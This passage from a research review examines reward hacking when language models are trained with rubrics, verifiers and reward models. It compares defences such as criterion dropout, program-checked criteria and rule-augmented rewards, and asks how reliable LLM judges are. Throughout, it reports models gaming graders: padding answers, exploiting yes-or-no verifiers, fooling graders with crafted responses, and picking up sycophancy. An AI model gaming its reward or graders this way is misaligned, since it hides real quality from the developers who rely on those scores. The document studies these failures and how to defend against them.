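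Some arithmetic shows the difference. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points. The first is always either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of only 1. In general, if δ is the answer's lead on a criterion with weight w, and f is the chance of dropping each criterion, then

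variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × (sum of w²δ² over all criteria)

An answer that depends on one trick therefore gives a less consistent training signal. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it is why the method works.

The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the model with 8 billion weights. The later scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

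| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, later | Science, peak | Science, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell by 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 points with none hidden. Stopping training at the peak would have worked much better than either, but developers would need a way to detect the peak. They could use the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much as the training judge.

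Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to track the panel's scores that takes fewer resources. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how probable those answers would have been if it had seen only the prompt. In all four main experiments, this measure had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. A developer can use it to detect when the model has stopped getting closer to the rubric, but not whether the rubric itself has left something out.

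Hiding too much of the rubric does harm. With about 60% of the criteria dropped, the later medical score was 27.7%, slightly worse than with none dropped. Rubrics also often state one requirement twice. If a developer drops each copy with a probability of 50%, the requirement is fully hidden only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped them together, which raised the later scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the comparisons they report.

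Most of these figures come from single training runs, and the one repeated experiment is a reason for caution. The team trained a model with 4 billion weights on medical rubrics twice, using ordinary dropout at 50%, and the later scores were 26.2% and 23.1%. The score without dropout was 23.2%, so dropout appeared to add three points in one run and nothing in the other. Chance could explain most of the medical results. The seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, and smaller models also improved there.

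### Checking criteria by program

Yu and colleagues, at Huawei, tried to make each criterion harder to cheat in tasks involving images, such as reading a chart or counting objects. When a criterion has a definite answer, a language model only extracts the value that the response gives, and an ordinary program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. An LLM judge assesses the other criteria, but it isn't shown the image because it might work out the answer itself and credit a response that never gave it. Failing any essential criterion reduces the reward to zero, so good presentation can't make up for a wrong answer.

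The team tested the grader on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 written to cause trouble. On the ordinary ones, the full method and three weakened versions were all between 94.6% and 95.3% accurate. On the troublesome ones, the full method gave false credit to 18.0% of responses designed to fool it, compared with 21.2% without the checking program and 22.4% when the language model could see the correct values. Testing only on ordinary responses would have given no reason to prefer the full method.

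Models trained this way averaged between 77.7% and 78.2% on 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data, while models rewarded only for correct final answers averaged between 76.4% and 77.4%. The original model scored 73.5%. These gains are consistent but modest, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the safeguards from the effect of having a rubric at all. The method is most useful where a criterion has a value that a program can check, such as the daily limit of paracetamol, and is of little use for judging short stories.

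### Adding rules to a reward model

AutoRule compares training on an ordinary reward model with training that also uses extracted rules. Wang and Xiong trained models for two passes through the data and tested them regularly on 128 prompts. After step 52, win rates began to fall for the model trained on the reward model alone and for one with a length penalty. The model that also used the extracted rules kept its win rate. On prompts from a different source, it finished about five percentage points ahead of the best alternative.

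The written rules may not explain this result. Another model, trained without them but with settings chosen to control length, held up equally well on the original kind of prompt. AutoRule's verifier also required every answer to be concise. In addition, a five-point lead on 128 prompts is a difference of about six prompts. Wang and Xiong suggest that yes-or-no verdicts are harder to exploit than a reward model's finely graded scores. But Mahmoud and colleagues also used verifiers that gave yes-or-no verdicts, and their models still exploited them extensively.

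### Rewards without written rules

None of this makes written rules worse than learned reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found their curve using such models, which contain no written rules. Wang and Xiong cite work by Singhal and colleagues in which rewarding length alone did about as well as using a learned reward model, so these models can depend heavily on a rule that nobody chose. A reward model trained on users' choices will also tend to learn their measured preference for sycophancy, and its developers can't remove that preference by deleting a written rule.

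Developers can read a rubric and look for ways to improve it. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted nearly 13,000 criteria by type and found that few penalised anything, which suggests adding more that do. Yang and colleagues describe a method that adds criteria against known tricks, and *RubricArmor* (2026) presents one that repairs defects in rubrics before training. But it is harder to notice what a rubric lacks than what it contains. Each repair also gives the model a new target. A penalty for long answers, for example, could teach it to leave out the warning that the parent needed.

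### How far LLM judges can stand in for people

In most of these experiments, a language model judged whether quality had fallen. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts, using about 3,200 verdicts on single criteria in each subject. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training verifier matched the experts about as well, scoring 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so when the panel rejected a criterion that this verifier had credited, the panel may have been wrong. The evidence against the weak verifier is better, because that verifier scored only 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

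The experts also checked verdicts on ordinary answers by older GPT-4 models. A judge that is reliable on those answers may be less reliable on answers from a model trained to earn credit, which is the problem the experiments were meant to study. The experts judged single criteria, not which answer was better overall, so only language models' judgements support the finding that the original model's medical answers were better. The extra length can be confirmed without a judge, but it is unknown whether doctors would mind it as much as the panel did.

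Fein and colleagues' test with human readers comes closer to what is needed. Their reward model lost most of its advantage over chance in predicting readers' preferences when the readers compared the AI stories it had scored highest and lowest, although picking the best of 64 stories is a much milder form of optimisation than training. Some of that loss may be due to the change from human writers to AI ones, and a test on randomly chosen pairs of the AI stories could have measured how much.
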